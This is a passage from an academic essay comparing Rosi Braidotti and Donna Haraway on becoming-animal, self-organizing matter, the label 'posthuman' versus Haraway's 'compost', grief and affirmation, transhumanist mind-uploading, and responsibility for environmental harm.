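Braidotti ranks them the other way, arguing in her 2006 article that becoming-animal contains no metaphor, whereas Derrida reduces animals to a general image of otherness. Her criticism of Derrida is unfair to his opening scene, where he explicitly denies that the cat is a figure for all cats, but it fits the rest of his essay better. Haraway herself says that the naked man's shame soon became a figure for philosophy's shame before all animals, and that the cat dropped out of the essay.

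Braidotti concedes that Deleuze's texts on becoming-animal can be "downright disappointing," but she says this is "not a tragedy," because she owes him no obedience. She thinks the best way to use a thinker who attacked fathers and masters is through "gentle but resolute betrayal," and she recommends reading Haraway in the same way. This defends Braidotti's use of the concept but does not answer Haraway's complaint about the chapter.

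Haraway seems to accept that distinction. "My Deleuze is Rosi Braidotti's feminist trans-mutant," she told Gane, "a very different kettle of fish." A note in *When Species Meet* confirms that she meant it. There she names Braidotti as her guide to learning from Deleuze and says Braidotti offers more than he does toward a better kind of globalization.

Buchanan (2024), in *Haraway against Deleuze, or, Must We Like Pets?*, defends Deleuze and Guattari's concept of becoming-animal. He argues that Haraway has not properly understood it, and that her own project glosses over the human exceptionalism in every encounter between people and animals, especially pets. The first charge does not answer her complaint. She acknowledges that Deleuze and Guattari were writing philosophy and not a treatise on wolves, and objects to their contempt for old women and small dogs, which a correct definition of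 the concept does not remove. The second charge is more serious. Haraway records her dog Cayenne's surgery and microchip, so she hardly hides human power, but her vocabulary of partners and "messmates" makes it easy to forget that Cayenne cannot refuse either of them.

### Does anything make itself?

Haraway rejects the first premise of Braidotti's argument. The technical term for self-making is autopoiesis, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela applied to living systems. An autopoietic system, such as a cell, maintains its own form and boundary while matter and energy flow through it. Braidotti applies the term to living matter in general and, following Guattari, to machines.

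Haraway told Gane that "nothing self-organizes," a point she credited to her graduate student Astrid Schrader. In *When Species Meet* she supports it with the work of the developmental biologist Scott Gilbert, who studies how growing organisms shape one another. The bobtail squid, for example, hatches without the glowing bacteria it will use for camouflage and collects them from seawater. Its light organ develops fully only after they move in, so the squid's genes alone do not build the finished organ. Haraway later adopted the word "sympoiesis," or making-with, for such processes. She thinks Deleuze and Guattari are better on this point than the biologist Lynn Margulis, her usual ally, because they do not build their world from self-contained units.

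Some of this disagreement is about words. Braidotti writes that living matter organizes itself "precisely because it is not disconnected from the rest of organic life," which Gilbert could accept. Haraway says that the word autopoiesis is not the main problem, and finds Cary Wolfe's revised version of it close to her own view. Yet Braidotti keeps the stronger formula in *A Theoretical Framework for the Critical Posthumanities*, where she still assumes "the primacy of intelligent and self-organizing matter" in the same passage in which she borrows Haraway's term "naturecultural."

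Braidotti and Haraway still disagree about whether anything lies behind the relationships between species. Braidotti believes that all species express one vital force, while Haraway believes in particular relationships, such as those between squid and bacteria or women and dogs, and sees no need for a further force that joins them. This disagreement also affects their politics. When Gane asked Haraway whether she saw hope in a vitalist opposition to the patenting of life, which would set life's own creativity against the market, she answered, "Is this vitalist? I don't know. It's not vitalist opposition." She preferred to work from inside biotechnology and build alliances there. The squid example supports Haraway on the biology, since it is hard to see what zoe adds to an explanation of the animal's light organ. Braidotti could answer that she needs zoe for ethics, to explain why people should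 care about creatures they will never meet.

### A pet, a patent and a clone

Haraway offers more than Braidotti on ordinary pets. She tells owners to learn what their particular dog wants and how it came to be the way it is. Braidotti warns against treating the dog as a child and calls "sofa-based companions" cyborgs, because they mix nature and culture. This reverses Haraway's classification, in which cyborgs are one kind of companion species. It also loses the connection between cyborgs and the recent history of information, since any dog of the last several thousand years would count as a cyborg.

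OncoMouse, the patented cancer mouse that Haraway calls her sister, is a harder case for her account of companion species because a laboratory mouse has few chances to train its keeper. Haraway admits that working animals haunt her and that acknowledgment is only the beginning of what people owe them. Braidotti better explains why the mouse exists, which is that a company found a way to own and sell a living process. But zoe is an awkward basis for sympathy with the mouse, because a tumor is also living matter that multiplies vigorously, and the idea of a generative force gives no reason to favor the mouse over its cancer. Braidotti has to fall back on Spinoza's question of what a body can do, by which the tumor counts as a harm because it steadily reduces what the mouse can do.

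Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Braidotti makes her the icon of the posthuman condition, "no longer an animal but not yet fully a machine," cut off from reproduction and descent. She also writes that Dolly died of rheumatism. Dolly did have arthritis, but vets put her down in 2003 because of a progressive lung disease, a cancer caused by a virus that sheep catch from one another. Dolly had also mated with a ram and borne lambs, so she was still an animal and was not cut off from reproduction. Her origin suits Haraway's account well because it involved many people and three ewes, one that supplied the cell, one that supplied the egg and one that carried the pregnancy.

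### Can relations bleed?

Both accounts put relationships first, and Panse (2025), in *There Are No Extinctions in Relations without Bodies*, considers this a fault in both. She argues that they "cannot register violence because they privilege relations over bodies." Violence happens to a body when someone crosses its boundary. Haraway and Braidotti present blurred boundaries as feminist and ecological, which Panse thinks is especially harmful when species are dying out and women are losing control over their own bodies. She also quotes Zipporah Weisberg, a scholar in critical animal studies, who accuses posthumanists of a "fetishization of boundary dissolution."

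Haraway has a good answer. "Individuals actually matter," she writes in a note to *When Species Meet*, though they are not the only things that do. She says she will run from other theorists if they call it uncritical humanism to worry about the suffering of an actual living being. Saying that relationships formed Cayenne does not make it any less wrong to kick her. Attention to relationships can also reveal violence that we would miss by examining one body. For example, loggers may never touch a bird but still cut down the only trees where it nests.

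Braidotti's account is more open to criticism than Haraway's. She can say that violence reduces what a body can do, as cancer does to the mouse. But she also writes that, as a woman, she feels closer to the "willing or unwilling providers of organs or cells" than to any idea of the inviolability of the human species. She means this as solidarity with beings whom others use. For Panse, the whole question is whether the providers are willing, and Braidotti's phrase passes over that difference. Extinction raises a similar problem. When the last bird of a species dies, zoe continues in the insects that eat it, so Braidotti needs a reason to mourn the bird other than zoe, the general force of life.

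## Is Haraway a posthumanist? Affirmation, compost and a disputed word

Although they disagree about zoe, Braidotti gives Haraway's work and her own the same name. In 2006 she classified Haraway's thought as "high posthumanism," a category she divided into two parts. One is the philosophical posthumanism of Foucault's generation in France, which attacked the humanist ideal of "Man." The other, which she calls post-anthropocentrism and considers less common, rejects human supremacy over other species. A thinker who holds both views is a posthumanist in her sense.

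Haraway criticizes both humanism and human supremacy. She told Gane that she was a Catholic who had refused the church but was "never able to be a secular humanist," and in her books on dogs she largely rejects human supremacy. Yet Braidotti quotes a 1997 passage in which Haraway recalls that racism and colonialism flourished during the Enlightenment but still calls herself a child of the Enlightenment and the Scientific Revolution. Haraway can still be called a posthumanist in Braidotti's sense, because Braidotti's posthumanists may keep humanism's better hopes. In *Affirming the Affirmative*, Braidotti proposes an alliance with the "neo-humanism" of critics who write about race and colonialism.

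Braidotti acknowledges that Haraway is "very cautious" about the word "posthuman." She says this is because Haraway gives priority to holding Europe accountable for colonialism and fascism. But Haraway gives quite different reasons in the interview Braidotti is responding to.

### From "post-humanist" to "compostist"

Haraway once used the word herself, in the subtitle of a 1992 essay, "The Human in a Post-humanist Landscape." Vilslev notes that Haraway never directly defines this landscape, but that it is a world in which man no longer rules from the center. The essay's two main figures are Jesus and Sojourner Truth, a formerly enslaved woman remembered for asking an Ohio audience in 1851, "Ain't I a Woman?" With that question, Truth claimed a place among women and showed that others had defined the group without her. Haraway saw the question as a way to imagine humanity without a closed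 definition. In 1992 she was criticizing the humanist ideal of Man, much as Braidotti does, and was still looking for a better figure of the human.

By 2006 Haraway said of the word "posthuman," "I've stopped using it," though she admitted to Gane that it was sometimes hard to avoid. She thought that enthusiasts for technological enhancement could too easily take it over as the name of the next stage of evolution. She also found it too narrow, because she wanted to question how people sort all living things into species, not only the category of the human. She had turned to companion species, she said, "to get away from posthumanism." She acknowledged that many posthumanists do not want enhancement, and she declared an alliance with N. Katherine Hayles, who insists in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) that information always has a material form.

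Two years later Haraway called the first part of *When Species Meet* "We Have Never Been Human," a play on Bruno Latour's title *We Have Never Been Modern*. *After Species Meet* concludes that people who were never human cannot be posthuman, and notes the irony that Haraway's book appeared in a series called Posthumanities. This argument works against anyone who thinks of the posthuman as a stage after the human, but it has little force against Braidotti, who also thinks that Man never accurately described humanity.

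In *Staying with the Trouble*, Haraway (2016) replaces "posthuman" with "compost," a word suggested by her partner, Rusten Hogness, who also suggested "humusities" instead of "humanities." In the chapter *Tentacular Thinking*, she writes that she is unhappy with posthumanism "even as I am nourished by much generative work done under that sign." Elsewhere in the book she declares, "I am a compostist, not a posthumanist." She still rejected the label in January 2026, when she told Laura Flanders, in *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind*, that she gets grumpy when people call her a post-humanist and replies, "No, I'm not post-human, I'm compost."

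### One word or two?

In *Telling Tales in Troubled Times*, a review of *Staying with the Trouble*, Richard Iveson (2017) complains that Haraway usually merges "the posthuman," a supposed being or event, with "posthumanism," a position that people reach by taking apart the traditional idea of the human. Someone can hold the position without believing in the being or event. Haraway's reply in the conversation with Flanders illustrates the complaint, because she answers the charge of being a posthumanist by denying that she is posthuman.

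Iveson concedes in a note that Haraway once separates posthumans from posthumanists. In *Tentacular Thinking* she complains that too many "Posthumans" have moved to the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch of human domination, and adds that posthumanists are "another gathering altogether." So she knew the distinction but did not keep to it. The capital letter in "Posthumans" puzzles Iveson, but it probably comes from Latour, because the sentence extends his contrast between "Humans" and the "Earthbound." Iveson also thinks that early in the book "posthumanism" chiefly means the tradition of Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who called animals "poor in world." If he is right, Haraway is rejecting a ranking of humans above animals that Braidotti also rejects.

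Braidotti answers the worry about enhancement by defining her posthuman feminism in direct opposition to transhumanism, the project of enhancing or transcending the human body through technology. Vilslev points out this opposition and concludes that the dispute is partly about definitions. Braidotti had distinguished two meanings of "posthuman" by 2006. In *Affirming the Affirmative*, she says that Deleuze offers a posthuman theory if the word means a wider range of things that bodies can become, but not if it means a celebration of the artificial.

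This shows that Braidotti does not want enhancement, but Haraway feared that other people would use the word as they liked, and this does not prevent that. Haraway's own terms have been misread too. Readers took the cyborg for a celebration of technology, and she admitted to Gane that too many people took "companion species" to mean cats and dogs. "Compost" may do better, since a word for decaying matter is unlikely to be used to promote immortality.

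Vilslev doubts that Braidotti's other criterion fits Haraway, because Haraway rejects the term "Anthropocene" and so would presumably not call herself post-anthropocentric. But Haraway rejects the term because it makes "Species Man" the one great actor in the Earth's history and treats everything else as background. This is an objection to human-centered stories, so it supports Braidotti's classification.

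### Minds on chips

Both women reject the wish to escape the body. When Gane asked whether anything prevents human consciousness from blending further with information technology, Haraway attacked the "blissed-out techno-idiocy" of people who talk about downloading consciousness onto a chip. She confirmed that she meant Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had described how a machine might copy a brain's activity into a computer. She called such plans "stupid and silly" and worth discussing only because "powerful people turn it into projects."

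Haraway's scorn for Moravec's idea of copying a mind into a computer does not refute it. Neither does her usual point that information is always material, since a computer is material too. Her account of relationships is a stronger objection. If a person comes to exist through a particular body and its dealings with other people, animals and places, a copied pattern of brain activity would leave out much of what made that person. A transhumanist could reply that the copy would form new relationships. Better computers would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what a person is.

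Braidotti describes the same dream as a "flight from the human embodied self, into the fake transcendence of a machine." She connects it with the market, which sells technology to individuals as a way to gain control over their lives. She also quotes Anne Balsamo, a scholar of technology and the body, who noticed that the fantasy of immortality had grown alongside a fear of resistant viruses and flesh-eating bacteria. People who dream of leaving their bodies are often anxious about them. Braidotti thinks flesh and machine depend on each other.

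Haraway gives the best reason for distinguishing transhumanism from posthumanism. Her *Companion Species Manifesto* traces the original cyborg of the space race to "imperialist fantasies of technohumanism." "Technohumanism" is an apt word because someone who hopes to upload his mind wants to keep the self-governing individual of humanism and discard only the body. On Braidotti's definition he is close to the opposite of a posthumanist, and a posthumanist would make the same objection to him that Haraway does.

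### What compost adds

Haraway's new word also connects human life and death with those of other creatures. Humus is the dark part of soil formed from decayed plants and animals, and she plays on the word's likeness to "human." In a compost heap, worms, fungi and bacteria feed on what other creatures leave behind, and she told Flanders that the result helps her onions grow. Humans, she writes, "are not in a separate compost pile." They live by consuming other beings and end as food for others. She has written that she loves the thought of her microbes taking over whatever is left of her body when she dies. "Posthuman" does not imply death, and some transhumanists use it for people who would never die.

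Haraway's compost metaphor does not by itself tell people how to behave, however, so she needs an ethics to go with it. Timeto (2020), in *Becoming-with in a compost society*, explains that the partners do not carry equal weight and that those more able to respond have more responsibility. Haraway accepts some killing of animals, but she had already argued in 2008 that people may not treat any class of beings as simply killable. Timeto finds a further demand in the later work that people not force animals to live, as industrial farmers do when they breed them for slaughter. She thinks this brings Haraway closer to the ecofeminists, who link the domination of women with that of nature, though Haraway has never adopted the political veganism that most of them support.

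Haraway tries the idea out in fiction. *Staying with the Trouble* ends with "The Camille Stories," about communities that settle in damaged places and try to heal them. Every child has at least three parents, and the pregnant parent chooses an animal from a threatened species as the child's partner. The first Camille, born in 2025, is bonded to monarch butterflies. Over five generations, ending in 2425, the world's population peaks at ten billion, then falls to three billion.

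In *Donna Haraway with Thyrza Nichols Goodeve* (2017), Haraway said that two feminist reviewers, Jenny Turner and Sophie Lewis, had accused her of racist and genocidal thinking over the stories. She was furious, and argued that if the left refuses to discuss human numbers, it leaves the subject to the right and to development professionals. That is a reason to discuss population, but it does not explain how the population could fall by seven billion without coercion, and a story can leave that explanation out.

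The Camilles are also genetically altered children, though Haraway does not alter the butterflies. A transhumanist would recognize the technique, but here the change is meant to help the child look after another species and does not raise the child above it. Haraway admits that the child bears the consequences of somebody else's choice. Her objection to transhumanism is therefore not to changing human bodies as such.

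### Affirmation and grief

Braidotti calls her ethical practice affirmation, by which she means turning negative experience and critique into new capacities to act. The idea comes from Spinoza, who distinguished emotions that increase a person's power to act from those that reduce it. In her 2006 article, she describes how people first step back from the resentment, paranoia and self-absorption that institutions tend to reward, which makes room for more useful passions and new ideas. For instance, a scholar whose colleagues dismiss her field might stop writing replies to them and start the research they think is impossible.

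Haraway calls her practice "staying with the trouble." She told Goodeve that it means stirring up strong responses to devastating events and affirming "finitude and both living and dying," without stories of apocalypse or salvation. Braidotti similarly rejects both euphoria and despair. Haraway also told Flanders that feminism is "an affirmative position in the world."

Braidotti and Haraway disagree about grief. In *Affirming the Affirmative* Braidotti calls mourning and melancholia a dominant ideology of capitalist culture. She objects to philosophers such as Derrida and Judith Butler, who in her view base ethics on irreparable loss. Haraway calls grief "a path to understanding entangled shared living and dying." She draws on Thom van Dooren's study of Hawaiian crows, which have lost most of their forest and, he argues, mourn their dead. He considers mourning the foundation of an informed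 response to extinction, because people have to understand what they have lost before they can change how they live. Braidotti allows for mourning, and had earlier asked feminists to mourn the old figure of Woman. But she treats it as something to get through, whereas Haraway wants people to go on remembering the dead.

Haraway's example of Navajo Churro sheep shows why this matters. In 1863 soldiers under Kit Carson killed the animals of the Navajo, or Diné, and marched the people to a prison camp. In the New Deal era officials again killed their sheep and goats, this time to prevent overgrazing. By the 1970s few Churro sheep were left. Weavers, herders and an animal scientist named Lyle McNeal then worked to restore the breed, and young Navajo and Hopi activists campaigned against coal mining on the same land. Braidotti could call this affirmation, since people turned a catastrophe into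 new abilities. Haraway would agree, but she says the first removal can be neither forgotten nor effectively mourned. An account of the recovery alone would give people little reason to ask what the government still owes.

Goodeve put to Haraway a related criticism from the media theorist Alexander Galloway's review of a book by Elizabeth Grosz. Galloway had complained that Deleuzian talk of joy and expansion clashes with fields that start from insufficiency and limits, such as disability studies. Haraway's phrase about affirming finitude directly addresses this criticism. Braidotti is more vulnerable to it, although she too asks how much change a body can take before it cracks.

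Braidotti writes that people draw energy from imagining a future they could live in, and she praises Haraway as a prophetic thinker. But Haraway told Flanders that she is "not very sympathetic to thinking about the future" and would rather improve the present, which she calls "thick" because it contains so much history. Her stories about five generations of Camilles show some interest in the future, but she treats them as an invitation to act now.

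### The modest witness

Braidotti finds something like affirmation in Haraway's "modest witness." The original modest witness was a seventeenth-century gentleman who watched an experiment and reported it as though who he was made no difference. Haraway keeps the duty to report but requires the witness to say where he or she stands. In Braidotti's reading, this figure "aims at witnessing, not at judging," and both she and Haraway refuse "negative criticism for its own sake." She adds that, for Haraway, one should never criticize anything in which one is not implicated.

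The reading fits part of what Haraway says. She complained to Gane about theorists who keep repeating the same critique of technology and miss the inventive work around them. In 2016 she praised the philosopher Vinciane Despret for having no interest in "discovering the stupidities of others." Her criticism of Latour in *Tentacular Thinking* is friendly. She shares most of his aims, but objects that he borrows the political theorist Carl Schmitt's picture of politics as combat with a worthy enemy, which keeps him inside the heroic stories he wants to replace.

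But Haraway also points out the stupidities of others with some relish, including Moravec's. She told Gane that she has "much more" sympathy with critical theory than Latour does, and described feminism as partly "an act of refusal" of the suffering in women's lives. Asked how to oppose a world in which everything becomes code, she recommended getting inside it "with plenty of refusals, but not just refusals." Even the passage that Braidotti quotes about the modest witness commits Haraway to "testing and attesting," which requires judgment, since a test that nothing can fail is worthless.

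Braidotti's qualification "for its own sake" protects her from the worst of this criticism. She also wants political resistance, and nothing in her article rules out targeted refusal. Her emphasis is still misleading, because refusal in Haraway's work has a purpose of its own and is not merely a stage on the way to something positive. In the 2026 conversation, Haraway said that a new manifesto would have to deal with the world of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and with "monocultures of the mind," her phrase for flattened, purely instrumental thinking. She wanted people to build the world they need and also to "say no to the world that we are given so easily."

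### Who answers for the damage?

If nobody acts alone, it may become hard to hold anyone responsible. Vilslev reports a common criticism, often from Marxists, that posthumanism is abstract, offers little challenge to the hierarchies that shape people's lives, and blurs who is responsible for what. She attributes it to Kristoffer Balslev Willert and to "Against Posthumanism," an article by Thomas Osborne and Nikolas Rose. If a chemical plant poisons a river, for example, a theorist can truthfully describe the poisoning as the joint product of pumps, bacteria, rainfall, regulators and shareholders, but the owners' lawyer could use that description to argue that the owners are not to blame.

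Braidotti's *Affirming the Affirmative*, written years before Osborne and Rose's work, can serve as a reply to them. In it she says that zoe "does not eliminate power differentials, but multiplies them along multiple axes," and asks people to be accountable for the environments they inhabit. On this view, a longer list of participants should lead to a closer study of who had power over whom, and the owners, who could have stopped the discharge, remain responsible. But she repeatedly says that "we" are in this together, which does not distinguish the owners from the people who drink the water.

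Haraway does better when she turns to history. She prefers "Capitalocene" to "Anthropocene" because humanity as a whole did not cause the damage, and she points to plantations, slavery, mining and the companies that still compete to burn the last fossil fuels. "Nothing is connected to everything; everything is connected to something," she writes. An investigator of the poisoned river could use this rule to look for the particular connections that did the harm.

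Haraway's idea of responsibility is less helpful once the investigator has found the plant's owners. She spells it "response-ability", by which she means a capacity to respond that people must cultivate. She told Flanders that this takes the place of a list of ethical rules. Her main example of its absence is Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whom Hannah Arendt described as unable to think about what he was doing. Haraway then asks whether "we" are his heirs. The question may disturb a complacent reader, but it puts people who fail to think about climate change beside a man who organized deportations to death camps. A court could convict Eichmann because it had rules about what a person may not do, and Haraway's account still needs such rules to distinguish the plant's owners from everyone else who failed to respond.
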